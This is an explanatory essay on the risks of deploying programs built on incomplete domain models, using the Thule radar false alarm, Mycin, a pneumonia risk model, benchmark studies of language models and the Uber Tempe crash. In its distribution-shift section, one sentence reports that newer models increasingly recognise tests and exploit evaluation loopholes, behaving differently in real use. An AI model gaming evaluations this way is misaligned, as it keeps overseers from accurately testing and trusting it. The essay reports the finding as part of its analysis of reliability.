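# Deploying programs built on incomplete understanding: the risks, and how to limit them while keeping the benefits

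## Programs, models and the world they act in

A computer program that acts in the world needs some account of the part it acts on, called its **domain model**. A program that sets drug doses needs a model of patients and drugs, and one that drives a car needs a model of roads, vehicles and pedestrians. Programmers may write the model as rules, or a computer may extract it from data, but either way it leaves things out. The program may therefore encounter an **unforeseen case**, a circumstance that neither the designers nor the data covered. Organisations deploy such programs anyway, because a partial model is often good enough and a complete one is never available. How to do this without causing serious harm is a question for engineers, doctors and regulators, and to some extent for philosophers, because it depends on how descriptions relate to the things they describe. The question is much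 older than present-day artificial intelligence (AI), and one well-documented early case dates from 1960.

### The moonrise alarm at Thule

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, three radar stations to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first stood near Thule, in north-west Greenland. Its four antennas sent out radio pulses in two flat fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. An object that climbed through the fans reflected the pulses, and a computer used the echoes to estimate its path and where it would land. Warnings went automatically to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

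The 1957 requirement for BMEWS called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon.

On 5 October 1960, days after the station had begun limited operation, the moon rose into the lower radar fan and, about twenty minutes later, into the upper one. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the station had sent many more pulses. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, from the early 1960s, the moon's echoes looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles on the screens.

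Accounts differ on how people recognised the error. Ray writes that no predictions of impact followed the alarm, and that NORAD's staff treated it as false for that reason. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same account in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Defense Department. So does Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a televised re-creation, which adds that the computers showed no point of origin either. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, date the alarm to 6 September. They write that the command centre had to confirm the alert by telephone with the station before it could warn the president or the bomber force, and that an Air Force captain at Thule asked for time, switched off the transmitter in the sector concerned and saw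 the echoes stop. (That test could rule out a fault in the receiver but could not by itself rule out missiles, whose echoes would have stopped too.) Time credits the engineer Brainerd Holmes with identifying the moon as the source, which he worked out in New Jersey from a description over the telephone. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, stresses ordinary political sense: the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, tensions were not especially high and the equipment was new.

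The missing impact predictions have the best support, since both official studies report them. If that account is right, the staff noticed that the system's outputs were inconsistent. Khrushchev's whereabouts are a different kind of evidence, because the system contained no information about them. It is also uncertain how calmly the staff reacted. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a routine check and others something close to panic.

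US Army engineers had shown that the moon reflects radar by bouncing signals off it in 1946, but doing so had taken special effort. The Pentagon research office's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (ODDR&E, 1961) describes how a lunar echo had been remarkable only a few years earlier, whereas the new transmitters produced so many that they were a nuisance. The designers did not connect this known fact about the moon with the power of the radar they were building. As Wright points out, the problem came to light only once the system was in use.

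The contractor's first proposal would have removed most, but not all, of the moon alarms. A visiting engineer then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. This eliminated the moon alarms because the radar had moved to another frequency by the time an echo came back from the moon. Ray records that the next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment, followed by alarms from satellites and their fragments, which engineers dealt with in July 1961. In each case, engineers corrected the domain model only after the false alarms had occurred.

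### Program, model and world

Smith, a computer scientist then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, told the story in 1985 to a congress of physicians who opposed nuclear weapons. The Defense Department was spending many millions of dollars on *program verification*, which tries to prove programs correct. Smith said that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm at Thule.

Smith's argument distinguishes the program, the model and the world. The program is a set of instructions, and its outputs have their effects in the world. The model lies between them. It is the world as the program's terms divide it up, for example into a certain number of objects with particular speeds and headings. Smith compared it to a pair of glasses through which the program looks at the world. Logicians have a well-developed theory of the link between programs and models, but Smith said there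 was no theory at all of the link between models and the world.

Smith held that this second link can never be perfect, because a model is useful only if it leaves things out. For example, the designers of a program that administers a drug might represent the rate at which the body absorbs it as proportional to the patient's weight, or to body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. Whichever they choose, they will leave out many other facts about the patient, because a program or person that tried to take account of everything would never get to the point of giving the drug.

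The injection, however, goes into the whole patient. The other half of the argument is that an action also affects whatever the model behind it omitted. Smith gives the everyday example of traffic lights. Many lights change when a detector under the road senses the metal in a waiting car, so their model in effect represents a road user as a large enough piece of metal. A bicycle often has too little iron to register, and the cyclist is left waiting at a red light. The timing of the lights also rests on an assumption about how long a vehicle needs to cross, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway over a junction when the cross traffic got its green light. In both cases the lights were in working order, but they controlled traffic that included road users their model didn't account for.

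A proof of correctness concerns only the program and its **specification**, the statement of what the program should do in each circumstance its designers foresaw. The specification describes the result, and the program gives the steps for reaching it. For a milk round, the specification might be to deliver once to every shop by the shortest total route, while the program would list the turns. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But people write both documents using the same model, so if the model leaves out the moon, both documents will too. Smith thought the word "correctness" was so misleading here that it was immoral, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

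Even within the model, a specification can fail to express what its author wanted. Suppose someone wants a program that splits a number into two factors, and specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes it and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification's author forgot to exclude 1. Even if the specification is amended so that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. For physical objects, the list of unstated requirements is endless. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power consumption, volume and price, but not that it must not hurl projectiles when somebody opens the door. Human suppliers use common sense to fill such gaps, but the programs of 1985 did not have common sense.

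Proofs still have value. Smith granted that trying to construct one forces designers to state their model explicitly, and that they find many ordinary mistakes along the way. Simulation is useful too, but it has the same limit because people build simulators from models. The Thule software would have passed its tests in a simulator whose Arctic sky had no moon.

Every model omits indefinitely many things, and most of the omissions do no harm. For example, the drug program works no worse for leaving out music. The failure at Thule happened because one omission mattered. The general argument shows that there will be omissions, but not how often a particular program will fail because of one. Estimating that requires examining the program and its subject. Subjects differ greatly in how often omissions cause failures. Smith borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd the idea of "systematic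 domains", where the relevant objects and relations are clear in advance, and gave warehouse inventories and the flight paths of airliners as examples. Negotiating an end to a conflict is at the other extreme. Some kinds of omission are also much easier to find than others.

People, like machines, reason from partial models. Smith thought that a person who had to decide within seconds whether to launch a nuclear strike should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer in that position. We expect people to be reliable rather than provably correct, and to notice when their instructions no longer suit the situation. NORAD's staff had no complete model of the sky either, but they had some time and several sources of information that did not all depend on the radar.

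### Written rules and learned patterns

Programs get their domain models in two main ways. The first is from human specialists, whose knowledge is written into an **expert system**, a program that applies their rules. Its builders might interview experienced physicians and write what they learn as rules of the form "if the patient has this sign and that test result, then suspect this disease". The program finds the rules whose conditions match the facts of a new case, draws their conclusions, and uses those conclusions to trigger further rules until it reaches a recommendation. Anyone who can read the rules can, in principle, see what the program takes into account.

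Omissions from the rules are harder to see. Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, attributed them to the way people write rules. A rule is an observer's description of what a skilled person does, and it misses much of the skill because the skilled person acts without consciously following steps. The rules also omit whatever the designers don't know. Denning imagined an expert system for medical diagnosis built before anyone understood the immune system. It could not represent immune diseases or notice, as medical researchers eventually could, that something was missing.

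The alternative is to let the program find patterns in examples. Denning illustrated the difference with a robot meant to hit home runs. One designer would measure the path of the ball, calculate a path for the bat to meet it, and write rules for each kind of pitch. Another would build a robot that swings, observes the results and gradually accumulates experience. Denning reported that rules for turning sound into text had failed, and that speech recognition researchers were already moving to systems that learned from samples of speech, which were making progress.

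A program of this second type is a **learned system**. Its behaviour comes from patterns in its **training data**, the examples it learns from. For speech recognition, these might be recordings paired with correct transcripts. The program starts with a large set of adjustable numbers and produces a guess for each recording. A procedure compares the guess with the transcript and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the numbers encode a domain model that nobody wrote down and nobody can simply read. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also learned systems. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and their developers then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers.

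A program might do well on its training data merely by memorising them, so developers keep back some examples, called the **test set**, to check it on. The **error rate** is the share of cases the program gets wrong. If it mistranscribes 30 of 1,000 test recordings, its error rate on that test set is 3 per cent.

Such a test can check Smith's second link, which a proof of correctness cannot, because the test cases (if they are real recordings) come from the world and not from a designer's description of it. But it checks that link only within the range of the sample. If a learned system at Thule were trained and tested only on data from hours when the moon was below the horizon, it could reach an error rate of zero and still raise the alarm at moonrise. Even a fair sample can miss rare cases. If a circumstance occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance that a random test set of 1,000 contains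 no instance of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90 per cent. A program that handles 100,000 cases a year will meet it about ten times a year. If the test set does contain one instance and the program fails on it, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, however grave the mistake would be in service.

Systems that learn from data therefore still have gaps, but the gaps arise differently. A gap in written rules comes from something the specialists or programmers did not know or did not think to say, while a gap in a learned system may come from something that was missing from the data or too rare in it to affect the result. In the abstract of a later talk, *Reckoning and Judgment* (University of Copenhagen), Smith classed both generations of AI, the newer one including deep learning, as "reckoning", by which he meant calculation.

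Smith ended the 1985 lecture by warning that "there will always be another moon-rise." If he is right, no program will ever have a complete model of its domain, and waiting for one means giving up whatever good the incomplete ones could do. We therefore have to decide which tasks to give programs whose models we know are incomplete, when they should hand a case to a person, what evidence to require before letting them do more, and whether the benefits are worth the mistakes that remain.

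## Four ways in which understanding can be incomplete

The domain model at Thule lacked the moon, but a program's understanding can be incomplete in other ways too. This section distinguishes four, because they call for different remedies. **Missing circumstances** are things that can happen but that the model omits. A **missing mechanism** means the program works but nobody knows why. **Missing information about the case** means the program lacks a fact about the particular patient or order it is dealing with, however good its general model is. **Missing knowledge of its own limits** means nothing in the program distinguishes the questions it can handle from those it can't.

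Several of these gaps appear in Mycin, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Mycin asked about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used it as his main example in a 1984 lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He did not dispute that, within its intended field, Mycin did better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

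### Missing circumstances

McCarthy began with the kinds of things Mycin could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Mycin represented patients only in part. It asked many questions about one patient but never compared two, so McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify it to learn from experience.

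Most of these omissions did not spoil the advice. A more serious one arose after the program was finished, when researchers found the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. A physician who typed in the bacterium's name got the reply "unrecognized response", a fairly safe failure because the physician would know to look elsewhere. But a physician who did not suspect the new disease, and entered only familiar symptoms and test results, would presumably have got no warning.

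### Missing mechanism

The manufacturer of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states on the package insert that how the drug works is unknown. This is common. Aspirin was in use for most of a century before anyone explained its mechanism. Drug companies have long tried substances on animals and taken the promising ones into human trials, and regulators can approve a drug that passes without anyone knowing how it works.

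Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls what builds up in this way **intellectual debt**. People benefit from an answer now and put off finding out why it is right. Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth incurring, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain how it works. He worries that machine learning extends the drug companies' method to many other subjects at once.

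Zittrain is concerned that, without a theory of how a system works, it is hard to predict what it will do with an unusual input. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. Systems also affect one another. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were setting prices automatically, the first at 99.83 per cent of the second's price and the second at 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and a used book about flies reached $1.7 million. Those rules were simple, and Zittrain expects interactions among thousands of learned systems to be much less predictable. He also fears that companies will be satisfied with answers and that research money will follow them, so that nobody goes back to look for the explanations.

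Zittrain proposes that society first record where it has put unexplained answers to use, then direct research to the uses that look most dangerous. A program that invents pizza recipes can go unexplained, but researchers should try to find the theory behind one that makes health predictions. Because companies keep much of the necessary data and code secret, he suggests copying these to academic institutions or holding them in escrow when a system is in wide public use. Many programs are less well tested than the comparison with drugs suggests. A new drug must normally pass controlled trials before sale, but many programs reach their users with much weaker evidence that they work.

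Researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps in understanding. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts inside a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain, which doesn't help with untreated patients. The researchers split the model's internal activity into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They then had a language model judge which of these features were not themselves evidence of the disease. This method can expose a particular shortcut, but it falls well short of fully explaining how the model reads an X-ray.

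Mycin also contained no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems*. But the specialists who supplied its rules had considered those mechanisms, and anyone who doubted a rule could ask them, whereas there may be nobody to ask about a learned system.

### Missing information about the case

A program may have a good general model but lack a fact about the case at hand, such as the result of this morning's blood test. A question or a measurement can fill this gap without any change to the program. The difficulty is recognising when the missing fact matters, though for some tasks there is an exact test for this.

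*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from the scoring systems that doctors use. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with diabetes already has two points, so their risk is high even if their blood pressure is unknown. But a 60-year-old with high blood pressure and no diabetes or heart failure has one point if they have never had a stroke and three if they have. Without knowing their stroke history, nobody can say whether their risk is high. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and T the threshold. The known facts are enough to give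 an answer if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the correct answer is "unable to determine".

Watanabe and colleagues gave eight language models cases of each type. With complete information, the models were right at least 93 per cent of the time. On the undecidable cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 11 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The best model reached 64 per cent without that instruction. A physician classified 125 wrong answers given with step-by-step reasoning and found that in 102 of them the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing fact. Ignorance of medicine was not the cause, because each model was tested only on scoring systems it had explained correctly.

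Real diagnosis is harder because the doctor must decide which facts to ask for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds from the first consultation to the choice of long-term treatment. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 per cent. On average, the models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, where they often didn't request the genetic results on which the treatment depended. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69), although this may be because better models are better at both asking and interpreting. Newer models also tended to score higher,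 so the latest ones probably do better than these figures.

The same thing happens outside medicine. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took factual questions and removed the detail that identified their subject. Five models asked for clarification only 34 per cent of the time, and the error rate among the answers they gave rose from 39 to 52 per cent. Running a model several times and comparing the results often fails to reveal that a programming request is incomplete. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically for 50 to 73 per cent of incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

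Grading partly determines how bad such results look. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the apparent safety of models changed with the choice of judge. A strict judge fails any answer that does not mention the missing facts, while a clinician might accept conditional advice that also says when to seek help. The choice of judge matters less for *ClinDet-Bench*, where arithmetic determines the right answer.

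### Missing knowledge of its own limits

In McCarthy's best-known example, Mycin was given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines and recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline "and nothing else". McCarthy granted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but said the patient would most likely have died long before then. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, he explained that the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic is working, and that the patient dies from this fluid loss. Mycin's rules led from facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting what would happen next.

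The fluid loss was a circumstance Mycin did not take into account. The advice was dangerous because it looked the same as Mycin's good advice. Mycin was built for blood infections and meningitis, and it had no way to detect that intestinal cholera was outside its field. It could detect unfamiliar words, but its rules contained the name of the cholera bacterium, and that was enough to produce a prescription.

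Specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. Some told McCarthy that Mycin could be sold to doctors if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy noted that the answer depended partly on the user, and he suspected that programmers underrate their users. A physician, for example, would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

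Modern systems give much fuller advice, but omissions are still the main danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 cases on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. General-purpose models did better when prompted for complete recommendations, which suggests that they had left out some things they could have supplied.

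A program can show users where its competence ends by attaching a confidence to each answer. This helps only if the program has good **calibration**, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. An answer given at 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Across 15 leading models and 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models did beat the human tester, so poor calibration can be improved. The usual fault is overconfidence, which researchers had already found in earlier neural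 networks, according to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026).

Larger models do not necessarily understand themselves better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would flatter a user. The largest models were not detectably better at this than small ones, and their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seemed to have learned how AI assistants behave in general. The tests covered behavioural habits rather than subject knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model can recognise a medical question it can't answer.

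### What the pneumonia model learned

Mycin's gaps came from what people had written down. The standard example of a gap that came from data is a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project. The researchers compared several learned systems. One measure was AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. On one set of data, a neural network, a program built from layers of adjustable numbers, scored 0.86. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77.

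Another program in the comparison, less accurate than the neural network, learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

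A program that sent asthmatics home because their risk was low would have taken away the care that made it low. The missing circumstance was an asthmatic with pneumonia who did not get intensive care. The data contained few such patients, and the program's advice would have created more. The usual test on held-back cases could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those cases had received intensive care too.

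The team had to assume that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but decided against using it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

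In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on 14,199 of these patients using a newer type of model that graphs each fact's contribution. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and it showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, noted that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under the care they actually get.

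Checks of a model's accuracy after it enters service can also miss the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. If there are 100 patients of each type and all are treated, 70 with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the first group still survive, but only 30 of the second do. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC, the hospital's measure of its accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because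 the survival rates of the two groups now differ more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen under simple conditions, but they did not show how often it does. The underlying difficulty is common in medicine. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that hospitals often learn outcomes only for the patients they chose to test, monitor or treat, so earlier decisions shape the data available for checking a new model.

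### Models that tie on the test

Any sufficiently accurate model of the pneumonia data would have learned that asthma went with survival. In other cases the data leave open what a model will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process has **underspecification** if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back cases from the same source. (The word here describes the training process, not a vague question from a user.)

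For example, suppose that every sick patient in the data has two signs of a disease, a and b, and every healthy patient has neither. A program calculates a score w₁a + w₂b, where a sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score should be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so training may stop at weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. The three resulting programs do equally well on the test set, because the signs occur together there as well. But for a patient with only sign a, they give scores of 1, 0 and a half.

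Real models have millions of weights or more, and training usually starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random values used at the start of the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on the types of camera in the training data. On a type absent from that data, their accuracy varied significantly more, and two models with almost the same calibration on the familiar cameras had markedly different calibration. The researchers found a larger effect with 50 copies of a model that recognises everyday objects. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones.

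Such models involve both an unknown mechanism and an unknown circumstance. Nobody knows which of the many possible patterns a particular copy relies on, and the difference shows only when the copy encounters something new. A good model may well be among the candidates, but the developer can't identify it with the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommended extra tests for the conditions that matter in use.

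Later work finds the problem in newer systems, to varying degrees. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of cases, though some training methods produced both higher accuracy and less disagreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random starting points. The models' predictions diverged partway through training. Larger models' predictions then slowly became more similar again, while smaller models' never did. Models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so the remaining differences were greatest where training data were scarce.

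Even the most capable models may reach a right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without an image. OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, got 66 per cent right with the images and 38 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without images fell to 20 per cent, apparently because it had relied on familiar combinations of questions and options. The older GPT-4o scored only 3 per cent without images because it usually refused to answer, as a medical program should when the image is missing.

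### Errors with other causes

Many wrong outputs have causes other than incomplete understanding. In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used an expert system called R1, later XCON, to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues describe how the company sorted reported problems by cause. Some came from incomplete knowledge of how to configure a machine. Others came from incorrect knowledge, a wrong description of a part, bad input data, or confusion by the person reporting the problem. The company made a particular person responsible for each type of real fault.

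A coding error makes a program depart from its specification, as when the specialists' rule calls for an extra cable and the programmer's code leaves it out. The gaps described above, such as the failure to account for the moon at Thule, can exist even in a program that meets its specification exactly.

A bad outcome does not always show that a model was deficient. If a program estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 10 per cent risk of dying and about 100 of them die, its predictions were sound, and no single death shows that they were wrong. But a new test might divide those patients into a group with a 2 per cent risk and a group with a 30 per cent risk, which would show that some of what looked like chance was missing information.

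A program may also be opaque to its user even though its makers understand it well, for example because they keep the code secret. Disclosure can fix that, but it can't reveal a mechanism that nobody knows. Conversely, anyone could read the asthma rule, and it was still unsafe as a guide to treatment. Deliberate misuse is also a separate problem, since a criminal can do harm with a program that works exactly as intended. Misuse and incomplete understanding overlap when an attacker exploits a gap in what is understood, as someone could with the altered photograph of the cat.

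### If all knowledge is partial

Doctors and engineers also work from incomplete models, so a gap in a program's understanding is not in itself a criticism. For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that if a physician took no action in any of their cases, there would be a potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of them, a worse result than for any of the AI systems. But programs differ in how large their gaps are, whether anyone knows where the gaps lie, and what happens when a case falls into one.

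R1 had gaps throughout its life. The first version had about 750 rules and made enough mistakes that Digital almost cancelled the project three times. By 1986 it had about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97 per cent of orders for the company's VAX-11 computers, and programmers were still changing it. The remaining gaps were small relative to the job. Digital employed people to find and correct them, and a mistake typically meant a customer waited for a part.

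The pneumonia project shows how much it matters to know where a gap in understanding lies. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern, and the researchers assumed the neural network had learned it too. The network was more accurate, but only the simpler model allowed the team to see the error and correct it before any patient was at risk.

The remaining difference is whether a program signals a gap in its understanding, and Mycin did so in one case but not in another. When given the name of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, it reported that it did not recognise the name. For a patient with cholera, it issued a prescription, and the patient's safety depended on a physician who knew what the prescription left out.

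## How gaps in knowledge turn into harm

A gap in a domain model causes harm only if a case falls into it, the program produces a wrong output that looks like its right ones, and the person, other program or physical safeguard that comes next lets the error through. At Thule, the rising moon sent the alarm to its highest level, but NORAD's staff did not act on it.

The chance that a single use of a program lets a dangerous error through is therefore a product of three chances:

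P(uncaught error) = P(case in the gap) × P(wrong output, given such a case) × P(nobody catches it, given a wrong output)

Suppose that one case in 10,000 falls into the gap, that the program gets half of these wrong, and that the people checking it miss one error in ten. The result is one uncaught error in 200,000 cases. A doctor with the same weakness who saw 4,000 patients a year would make the mistake about once in 50 years. A program that handled 20 million cases a year would make it about 100 times a year, because every copy has the same gap, though one correction can also repair every copy. The three chances also affect one another. For example, people tend to check a program less carefully when it seldom fails, so they may miss a larger share of its errors.

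Some safety engineers think it is misleading to look for a failure at each step. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take this view in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies an established method of hazard analysis to AI. They treat an accident as a system leaving its safe limits, which can happen even when every component behaves as intended. Both driving cases below fit that description better than they fit the idea of a broken part.

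### When the cases change

A program can also become less reliable even when none of its cases are wholly new. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it handles in use. Suppose a program gets 2 per cent of ordinary cases wrong and 40 per cent of cases of one unusual type. If the unusual type makes up 1 per cent of the test set, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40, or about 2.4 per cent. In a hospital where it makes up 20 per cent of cases, the same program has an error rate of 9.6 per cent, even though the test result was accurate for the cases tested.

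In that example only the mix of cases changes. A shift is more troublesome when the same facts come to predict a different outcome. If hospitals had stopped giving intensive care to asthmatics with pneumonia, for example, those patients would have had a higher risk of death, but a model trained on the old data would still have predicted a low one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, the newest systems may behave differently in real use than in testing, even on cases that closely resemble the test.

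### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

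The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then predicted each object's path from the typical goal of its class and the object's recorded positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

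The software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman. The radar first registered her as a vehicle, and 0.4 seconds later the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown object. The classification then alternated between vehicle and "other" until 2.6 seconds before impact, when it changed to bicycle. After most of these changes, the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record some of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, although she was walking across the road. It didn't place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to steer around her.

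The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crossing. It could still have predicted from a person's movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Uber already had the knowledge that was missing from its software. It used motorised dummies to train its test drivers for people who crossed in the wrong place, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

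Several safeguards could still have prevented the death or made it less likely, but Uber had removed or weakened them. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid braking violently at false alarms, and it did not warn the driver when that second began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the delay, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the software recognised the danger.

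The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The remaining safeguard was the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

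The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross, which drugs may have affected. They considered gaps in the software normal for a system under development and thought the danger depended on what other safeguards were in place.

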